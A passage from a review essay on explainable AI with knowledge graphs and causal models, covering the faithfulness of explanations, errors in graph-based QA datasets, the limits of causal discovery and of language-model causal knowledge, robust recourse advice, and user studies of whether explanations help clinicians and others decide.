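| Kelpie on an embedding model | Does the prediction fall after deletion and retraining? | Fails for most top-ranked predictions |
| Language model with a constrained path | Does the answer depend on the path? | Passes on average, uncertain for a single answer |

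The two designs that pass outright leave the final step to a simple program, and their explanations are guaranteed to be faithful only to that step. For the other designs, a developer can choose the test that matches the claim. Telling a doctor "the model relied on this gene" requires an intervention on that model. Telling a biologist "this pathway drives resistance" also requires repeated training runs, control data and an experiment on cells.

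## Whether the graph itself can be trusted

AnyBURL's explanations are faithful by design because the rule it displays produces the score. If a triple behind that rule is false, the explanation still correctly describes how AnyBURL reached its answer, but the answer is based on false information. Tests of faithfulness can't detect this because they only compare the explanation with the model.

### Gaps and errors in knowledge graphs

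A missing link can produce a false explanation even when every recorded fact is true. Suppose a drug binds two proteins, A and B, and relieves a disease by acting on B. The graph contains both bindings and a link between A and the disease, but it lacks the link between B and the disease. A rule learner could then correctly predict that the drug treats the disease, and give its binding to A as the reason. Each step on that path is true, and the path did produce the prediction, but the drug doesn't work through A. A chemist who believed the explanation might redesign the drug to bind A more tightly and B less, and so remove its effect.

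People can also misread a missing link in the graph as evidence that no relationship exists. TxGNN's graph lists no drug for 92% of its diseases. For any one of them, there may be no drug that works, nobody may have tried one, or nobody may have added an existing treatment to the graph.

A graph contains only what researchers chose to study, so its gaps are spread unevenly. Suppose they have tested one gene against 200 diseases and another against 5, and each test has a 10% chance of finding a link. The first gene will have about 20 links and the second probably one or none, even if both matter equally. Explanations based on the graph will then mostly use the first gene.

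Question sets built on knowledge graphs contain many errors as well. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked over 1,000 questions and answers from 16 such sets. On average, only 57% of the answers were correct, with 52% correct in WebQSP and 49% in CWQ, the two sets that most studies of language models with graphs rely on. In WebQSP, the recorded answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", and the answer to who is president of Peru now is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

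These figures include mistakes by the people who wrote the answers, so they are not error rates for the graphs. They also include questions with no clear answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living, since several well-known people and characters share that name. But the audit changes how we should read the scores on these tests. Graph-constrained reasoning scored 92.6% on WebQSP, so it must often have matched answers that the auditors would reject as wrong, outdated or incomplete. A program that looks up Peru's president in Freebase, which closed in 2016, can get credit for naming Humala, while a language model that names the current president is marked wrong. Part of the graph systems' advantage over unaided models may therefore come from repeating Freebase's old facts. *CBench* (2021) had warned that graphs keep changing while the question sets built on them stay fixed.

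The auditors also built a replacement from Wikidata, a graph that volunteers still update. A language model writes each question along with a formal database query, and a program keeps the question only if the query returns the expected answer. In a sample of 300 questions, 96% were accurate. Because the program checks answers only against Wikidata, it can't detect errors in Wikidata itself.

### Recording where facts came from

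Chari and colleagues want explanations to include provenance, a record of what knowledge a system used and how people obtained it. Two standards for recording provenance are PROV-O, a vocabulary for describing sources and processing steps, and nanopublications, which package a single claim with its source and publication details.

If the triple (Peru, president, Ollanta Humala) came with the dates 2011 to 2016, a program could tell that the triple doesn't answer a question about the present. The record for the triple linking protein A to the disease might show whether the link came from a laboratory experiment or from a program that scanned abstracts. If a journal retracted the source paper, curators could find every triple that depended on it.

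Provenance helps least with gaps, since a missing fact has no record. Recording tests that found nothing would at least distinguish relationships that were tested and not found from those never tested. Documenting every triple takes work and makes explanations longer. A well-documented triple may still be false, because its source can be wrong.

### Why data often can't direct the arrows

The facts in a knowledge graph can usually be looked up one by one. The arrows in a causal graph are harder to check, because different graphs can predict exactly the same data. Take three variables: how much people exercise (E), how well they sleep (S) and how good their mood is (M). Three graphs are all believable:

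- E → S → M: exercise improves sleep, and sleep improves mood.
- M → S → E: a good mood improves sleep, and rested people exercise more.
- E ← S → M: good sleep improves both exercise and mood.

In all three, people who exercise more are in a better mood on average, but the connection disappears among people who sleep equally well. The probability of any combination of the three can be written in a form that fits each graph:

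P(E) P(S|E) P(M|S) = P(M) P(S|M) P(E|S) = P(S) P(E|S) P(M|S).

The expressions are always equal, so we couldn't distinguish the graphs even with survey data from a million people. But only the first graph implies that an exercise programme would improve anyone's mood.

Data can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow. If exercise and mood both affected sleep but not each other (E → S ← M), they would be unrelated overall but related among people who sleep equally well. Statisticians call S a collider. The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, looks for such patterns by testing which variables become unrelated when others are held fixed. It leaves the remaining links without a direction. Other methods direct more links by making an extra assumption, such as that the random influences don't follow a bell curve.

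A hidden common cause makes matters worse. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, use the finding that countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79. Two models approximate the data:

- laureates = 2 × chocolate + noise
- chocolate = wealth + noise, and laureates = 2 × wealth + separate noise

One more unit of chocolate brings two more laureates in the first model and none in the second. If nobody recorded wealth, a method that assumes there are no hidden common causes has to account for the correlation with an arrow or a chain of arrows between chocolate and laureates. Methods that allow for hidden causes leave more links undecided. Data alone is therefore often not enough to identify the one true causal model that Karimi sets as the standard for explanations.

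### Discovery methods on simulated and real data

Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data, because they know the true graph. Around 2018, a new family of methods began to do remarkably well on such tests. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found a likely reason. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus fresh noise, so variation builds up along the arrows. If A has a variance of 1 and B = 1.5 × A + noise, with a noise variance of 1, then B has a variance of

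1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25.

Sorting the variables by variance therefore nearly recovers the causal order. Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple program that does this, then uses ordinary regression to choose each variable's causes from those earlier in the order. The program matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, these methods no longer recovered the true graph.

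This clue is rarely available in real data, because a variable's variance depends on its units. Switching a length from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000. In a real protein dataset, the order of the variances matched the accepted causal order for 57% of paths, compared with 50% expected by chance and more than 94% in the team's simulations.

Newer methods are trained on many simulated systems before being applied to the data in question. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 old and new methods on 1,200 simulated systems, some modelled on real processes or scientific formulas, and on 13 real datasets. The table gives F1 scores for the arrows each method found, where 1 is the best possible score.

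| Method | Abstract simulations | Simulated processes | Scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause scored highest on all three kinds of simulation, but its score fell by two thirds on real tables. Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained method can score well because the test systems resemble its training systems. On one set of simulations, more data raised FoundCause's score from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. The real tables are an imperfect test because their reference graphs come from experts or experiments, and nobody has verified that the graphs are complete.

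*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested causal discovery methods on data from 2,901 US firms over 31 quarters. Annotators judged which of 71 corporate actions directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts. The team measured how often each method ranked an item that an action directly affects above one that the same action doesn't. The discovery methods did this 53% to 70% of the time, even with settings chosen to fit the annotators' answers. A simple measure of how closely each action and item move together over time did it 82% of the time.

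The simple measure may have scored 82% without finding causes. Some items, such as certain balance-sheet totals, may respond to many actions, and a method can score well by always ranking them high. When the team compared only pairs that shared an item, the simple measure's score fell to 64% and the best discovery method's to 58%.

Part of the difficulty lies in the data. The team's test needed about 750 occurrences of an action to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation), and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. Actions also occurred in groups, and the effects of two actions that always occur together can't be separated. The expert graph has weaknesses too, since all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 pairs labelled as direct effects.

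Karimi argues that causal explanations should hold up better when conditions change. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) reports that Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this kind of claim on 16 real datasets and found no case where a model restricted to causal features predicted better in a new setting than one that used every feature. This doesn't refute the theory, because the causal features may have been the wrong ones, but it does count against relying on the graphs that current methods find.

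### Graphs written by language models

A language model can suggest arrows without any data, using only the variables' names. The survey *Deep Causal Learning* (2022, later updated) reports early tests by Kıcıman and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat data-driven methods at deciding which of two variables causes the other. Data-driven methods can be inaccurate at this task. On a standard collection of real pairs, two specialised methods tested in *FoundCause* (2026) chose the right direction only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

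Zečević and colleagues argue that language models are "causal parrots". A scientist can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both on many mountains, while a language model can learn it from a Wikipedia sentence that says so, and will learn false claims the same way. On this view, a language model answers causal questions correctly when its training text contained the answer.

The objection matters most for tests that use famous graphs. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 the names and variables of three small, widely used graphs, and it reproduced every arrow. It could have inferred some arrows from the variable names. But *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) gave gpt-5-nano only the name of one of these graphs, a lung-disease graph called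 Asia, and the model still reproduced nearly all of it. It reproduced little or nothing of the other graphs in that test.

Srivastava and colleagues then used four graphs that experts published after the models' training data ended. A method based on a language model scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. The new graph may also be harder, because the five experts behind it disagreed a good deal and kept any arrow that two of them supported. Starting the PC algorithm from the language model's graph raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67, higher than either method achieved alone.

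Memorisation doesn't seem to explain all such gains. *DMCD* (2026), another method that combines a language model with data, replaced variable names with neutral labels, reworded the variables' descriptions, and found no sign that its results depended on memorisation. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found that combining a language model with data helped no more on graphs the model could recognise than on others. It calls its audit inconclusive, partly because a language model produced the recognition scores.

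Srivastava and colleagues point out that even a perfect memory would be useful only for links that science has already established. The risk is greatest for new links, which are often the ones a researcher wants explained. Scoring new links is also uncertain. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) notes that reference graphs reflect experts' choices about how much detail to include, so an arrow counted as an error may be a real effect.

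Reasoning with a graph is a separate skill, and newer models are better at it. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% of generated causal questions correctly and one version of GPT-5.5 answered 81.4%. But their scores on questions about colliders were almost the same, 55.6% and 56.9%.

### Advice that allows for a wrong model

Someone who can't establish the right causal model can look for advice that works under several. The rejected loan applicant needed 25,000 more points, and $10,000 of extra income was enough if she saved 30% of it. If she saves a share s of any extra income, the raise she needs is

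25,000 / (1 + 5s).

That comes to about $8,300 if she saves 40%, and $12,500 if she saves 20%. A lender who thinks any share from 20% to 40% is possible should recommend $12,500. If income might have no effect on savings, the safe figure is $25,000, the same as in the advice that ignored causes. Causal knowledge therefore helps the applicant less when the advice has to work under more models.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can generally guarantee such advice without the true equations, whatever data they have. The exception is a change that affects no other feature. The team therefore aims for advice that will probably work. One of its methods considers many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data, and recommends an action only if

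average approval score − γ × (spread of the scores) ≥ 0.5,

where γ sets how cautious to be. With γ = 2.5, an action with an average score of 0.60 and a spread of 0.05 fails, because 0.60 − 0.125 = 0.475. A second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations and uses the average effect of an action on similar people.

The team tested both on a partly simulated loan dataset whose true equations were available for checking. The last column gives the size of the recommended change relative to each feature's range.

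| Basis for the advice | Advice that worked | Change required |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8% |
| One set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4% |
| One set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6% |
| Many possible equations | 100% | 18.0% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7% |

Advice based on a single fitted model usually failed. Considering many models fixed this and required about 14% more change from applicants than the true equations would have, while the second method required 50% more. These results are for a lender that uses logistic regression. With a random forest, even advice from the single models worked over 90% of the time. All the methods took the causal graph as known and treated only the equations as uncertain, so a missing or reversed arrow could still make the advice fail.

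### Stopping when the remaining models agree

A researcher who can run experiments may not need to find the one correct graph. The program by Khanzadeh and colleagues, which tests competing accounts of a neural network, applies to causal models in general. It certifies that the remaining models predict the same result for every permitted intervention, even if they differ in other ways.

In the sleep example, suppose the researcher only wants to know how exercise affects mood. The researcher starts an exercise programme, and mood doesn't change. This rules out the first graph. The other two disagree about what better sleep would do, but both imply that exercise has no effect on mood, so the researcher can stop. Learning what better sleep would do takes a second experiment. In general, if the candidate graphs fall into C groups that make different predictions and each experiment has a yes-or-no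 result, identifying the right group takes at least log₂ C experiments in the worst case, rounded up, which is two experiments for three groups.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that records alone can't provide such a certificate when the candidates differ only in situations that never occur in the records. The certificate also covers only interventions within a cost limit the researcher sets. Raising the limit makes the certificate more useful but can require more experiments, and finding the lowest-cost informative experiment can take an impractical amount of computation.

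The exact guarantee also requires trying different interventions on the same case. This is easy with a neural network, which can process many edited versions of the same image. Medical researchers can't do this with a patient, so they would have to compare groups of patients, and the certificate would not be fully certain because the groups could differ by chance.

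## Whether the explanations help people decide

Even a faithful explanation from an accurate graph won't help a doctor who misreads it. Studies of how people use explanations measure four outcomes, and one can improve while another gets worse. They measure whether people like the explanation, whether they trust the prediction more, whether they understand the model better (usually tested by asking them to predict its output for new cases), and whether they make better decisions.

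More trust is a gain only if it goes to the right predictions. A simple measure is

discrimination = share of right predictions accepted − share of wrong predictions accepted.

Suppose a doctor accepts 70% of right predictions and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. Her discrimination, the gap between the two rates, is 30 points in both cases, so the explanations only made her more likely to accept predictions, right or wrong. But if three quarters of the predictions are right, her accuracy still rises from 67.5% to 77.5%. Better accuracy in a study is therefore weak evidence that people learned to spot mistakes.

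*Engaging with AI* (2025) measured people's reliance on right and wrong AI suggestions separately. People followed the AI more selectively when it also asked them questions, but visual explanations made no significant difference.

### Medical experts and TxGNN's paths

Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN's path explanations on five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions about whether a drug could treat a disease, 12 of which were correct. They saw a path through the knowledge graph for some predictions, and only the prediction and its confidence score for the others.

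| Average | Score only | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

The seemingly large gain could have come from experts agreeing with more predictions when they saw paths. Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so experts who went from accepting half of them at random to accepting all of them would have improved from 50% to 75%, which is close to the measured change. To rule this out, we would need to compare how many of the four wrong predictions the experts rejected with and without paths. The experts also spent three times as long on predictions with paths, and the extra thought may have helped by itself.

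The sample was small, and Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot. The accuracy result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), with no adjustment for testing several outcomes. The experts liked the paths, and 11 of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. But the team had chosen paths over two other displays partly because users in an earlier design study preferred them. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) found only two papers about helping people understand such explanations, and one of them was that design study.

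### What oncologists asked for

CLARIFY, an EU-funded cancer project, built a model that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return. The model used a knowledge graph of 1,348 patients and was right for 68% of 200 patients held back for testing. To explain a prediction, the system showed the few earlier patients who had most influenced it.

In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (2023), Anjara, Janik and colleagues showed a prototype to ten oncologists at a Madrid hospital and asked them to say whatever came to mind. The oncologists found the risk score clear but insufficient. When the explanation appeared, seven said they were confused or misled. Some thought the score came from the two or three patients on the screen rather than from more than a thousand.

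They saw little use in the details of the other patients, or in a table of facts about their own patient that they already knew. They wanted to know:

- which factors raised the risk most, in order of importance
- how accurate the model was
- how many patients it had learned from, and how the team had selected them
- how the risk would change with a different treatment.

The developers had spent months collecting requirements from clinicians, but nobody had specified how the system should report its accuracy. Four of the ten oncologists found the prototype useful, and three would have recommended it to a colleague. The explanation gave one oncologist a reason to doubt a prediction, because the patient it presented as similar had received different surgery and treatment.

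CLARIFY also built models on ordinary tables and explained them with Shapley values, but the ten oncologists saw only the graph version. A ranked list of Shapley values would have addressed their first question. It is unknown whether the list would have improved their decisions, and the study had no comparison group to show whether the graph version did.

### Nine questions, two kinds of structure

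The oncologists' complaints fit the nine types of explanation that Chari and colleagues list. The table compares the questions that can be answered using a path through a medical graph with those that can be answered using a causal model of the disease and its treatment.

| Type and question | Graph path | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based: where else has this advice applied? | Only if the graph records past cases | No |
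| Contextual: what about the situation prompted it now? | Only if the graph includes the situation | Only if its variables do |
| Contrastive: why this drug and not my usual one? | Partly, by comparing two paths | Yes, if it covers both drugs |
| Counterfactual: would the advice change if the patient had a high heart risk? | No | Only together with the program that gives the advice |
| Everyday: why wear gloves with high-risk patients? | Yes, if the graph holds the reason | Yes, if it covers infection |
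| Scientific: what is the biological basis? | Yes | Yes, if it includes the mechanism |
| Simulation-based: what happens if we follow the advice? | No | Yes |
| Statistical: what share of similar treated patients recovered? | No | Yes, if fitted to patient records |
| Trace-based: what steps did the system take? | Only if the program computed the prediction along the path | No, unless it models the program itself |

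CLARIFY gave a case-based answer to oncologists who mostly had other questions. They needed a simulation-based answer, which requires causal knowledge, to learn what a different treatment would do. A TxGNN path is best suited to the scientific question. None of the nine explanation types covers how often the model is right, and neither a knowledge graph nor a causal model can show this without test results, which any system could display next to its prediction.

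### Pictures of reasoning when the answer is wrong

LinkQ is a program in which a language model turns a question into a formal query and runs it on a knowledge graph. The program draws the query as a small graph so that users can check which entities and relations the query uses. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, observed 14 practitioners using LinkQ on Wikidata and a cybersecurity graph. The team chose some questions that the language model was known to get wrong.

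Even experts in knowledge graphs tended to trust the wrong answers when the drawing matched how they would have searched the graph themselves, or when the written summary sounded plausible. Some invented circumstances that could make a blatantly wrong answer true. People with less experience of graphs mostly ignored the drawings and used the chat window. A visible path didn't prevent overtrust, but the study can't show how much the drawings added to it because there was no group without drawings.

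A controlled experiment from 2026 separates the format from the content. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, had a language model lay out its reasons as an argument map, with premises that support or oppose a conclusion, and then presented the same reasons as either text or a graph. These maps are not knowledge graphs, although many of their boxes contain short triples. With 204 participants, the effect depended on the task:

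| Type of problem | Effect of the graph on trust calibration | How the graph felt, compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | Better | More demanding, less satisfying |
| Visual reasoning | Worse | More engaging, more helpful |

Calibrated trust means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. In both kinds of problem, people preferred the format that calibrated their trust less well, so a developer who chose by satisfaction ratings would have picked the wrong one. For verbal problems, the graph helped more on hard questions and among people who scored higher on analytical thinking.

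The content of an explanation also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often people believed wrong answers from a language model. People who couldn't solve a problem themselves judged answers much better with an explanation than with the solution alone. Giving points both for and against the answer made them less likely to believe a wrong one. Even so, people who said they knew the answer immediately had a false-trust rate of 28.6% with this format. A TxGNN path contains only points in favour, so adding the best evidence against a drug would be an easy change to test.

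People may also ignore an explanation. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answer, and some dismissed or overlooked explanations when they felt sure of the topic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice that an AI was wrong. When the answer was right but the explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than mistakes in text.

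### Causal information in familiar decisions

We can ask whether a causal model helps people make decisions at all before testing whether it helps them judge an AI. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) gave people in the United States short multiple-choice problems that involved no AI predictions, with or without a causal diagram. In one problem, a new student wants to avoid gaining weight, and the diagram shows what affects body weight. The team marked maintaining a healthy diet as the best answer.

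| Decision | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Managing diabetes, people without the disease | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Reducing risk in retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% |

The last row combines diagrams with written causal information, which also lowered accuracy on the weight problem, to 82.7%. The first row is from 1,146 people, and the team replicated the first two results with new participants. The third row is from only 23 people, and the drop was not significant.

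Confidence changed in the same directions. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 83% to 70% on the weight problem. Among people without diabetes, it rose from 42% to 69% on the diabetes problem. The diagrams were not too hard to read, since people correctly answered about 80% of problems about invented machines, robots and aliens from causal information alone.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe, but the evidence is mixed. On a second diabetes question, causal information made no clear difference to people without the disease. On the savings question, people who thought they knew less than others had the largest drop in scores with a diagram, from 80.6% to 51.6%, although the theory predicts the smallest drop for this group. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically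 reliable.

In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) repeated the weight and savings problems with 337 people, added two on diabetes, and had participants explain their choices. Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. People did worse when the text partly matched their beliefs and better when it didn't match at all, perhaps because they could then ignore it. People who relied only on a diagram also did better.

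Some of the measured harm may come from participants weighing practical matters that the researchers' answer left out. One participant explained that they preferred regular exercise because a healthy diet is hard to keep up every day. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but a dietitian might not.

The amount of information also affects how well people decide. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) found that people decided better with only the relevant causal paths, and worse with extra ones. Highlighting the relevant paths in a full diagram worked about as well as removing the rest. Karimi's standard is a complete and true causal model, but showing a patient all of that model could work less well than showing a small part of it.

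### "If" against "because"

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared two ways of wording the same reason, neither of which required a causal model of the world. Participants saw 16 verdicts from an app on whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactuals like "if he hadn't eaten, he would have been over the limit", and the other read causal statements like "he was under the limit because he had eaten". Other participants saw an app that judged the safety of chemicals, with the same numbers under unfamiliar names.

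In the first experiment, 177 people then predicted the app's verdicts on 16 new cases. They had rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but they predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation. They got 66% right for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Here the counterfactual group did better overall, but the better wording in each case was the one that mentioned the danger: counterfactuals when the true verdict was safe, and causal statements when it was unsafe.

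The app was always right in those experiments. In two more experiments, with 370 people in total, every verdict and explanation was wrong. People's own decisions matched the wrong verdicts 43% of the time for alcohol and 53% for chemicals. Knowing something about drinking evidently protected people somewhat, while the wording of the explanations made no difference. An app that is always wrong is easier to catch than one that fails occasionally, so the results are weak evidence about rare errors. Every group got some explanation, so the experiments can't show whether either wording was better than none.

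### A trial that would settle it

The missing experiment would give doctors real predictions, some of them wrong, and randomly vary only the explanation. Five groups would be enough:

1. No AI at all.
2. The prediction and its confidence score.
3. The same, plus a graph path that tests on the model have shown it relied on.
4. The same as group 2, plus an equally long path of true facts that the model did not rely on.
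5. The same as group 2, plus a causal model's estimate of what each treatment would do.

The main results would be the shares of right and wrong predictions that doctors accept, and the quality of their final decisions. The researchers would also record time and satisfaction, but wouldn't count either as success. Group 4 controls for the extra reading and for the persuasive effect of any sensible path. If groups 3 and 4 both accept more predictions, whether right or wrong, the paths persuade doctors without helping them judge the predictions. If group 3 rejects more wrong predictions than groups 2 and 4, seeing the model's actual reasons helps doctors.

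Such a trial needs many more wrong predictions than earlier studies included. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 50% to 40%, it needs roughly 390 independent judgements of wrong predictions per group. If each doctor saw 40 predictions, 10 of them wrong, each group would need at least 39 doctors, and more in practice because one doctor's judgements resemble each other. The TxGNN study had 48 judgements of wrong predictions across both conditions.

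Half of the cases should involve diseases the doctors treat every week and half rare ones, since causal information seems to affect familiar and unfamiliar decisions differently. Reports from the CKG Clinical Explanation Engine could go through the same trial, with recommended tests in place of drugs.
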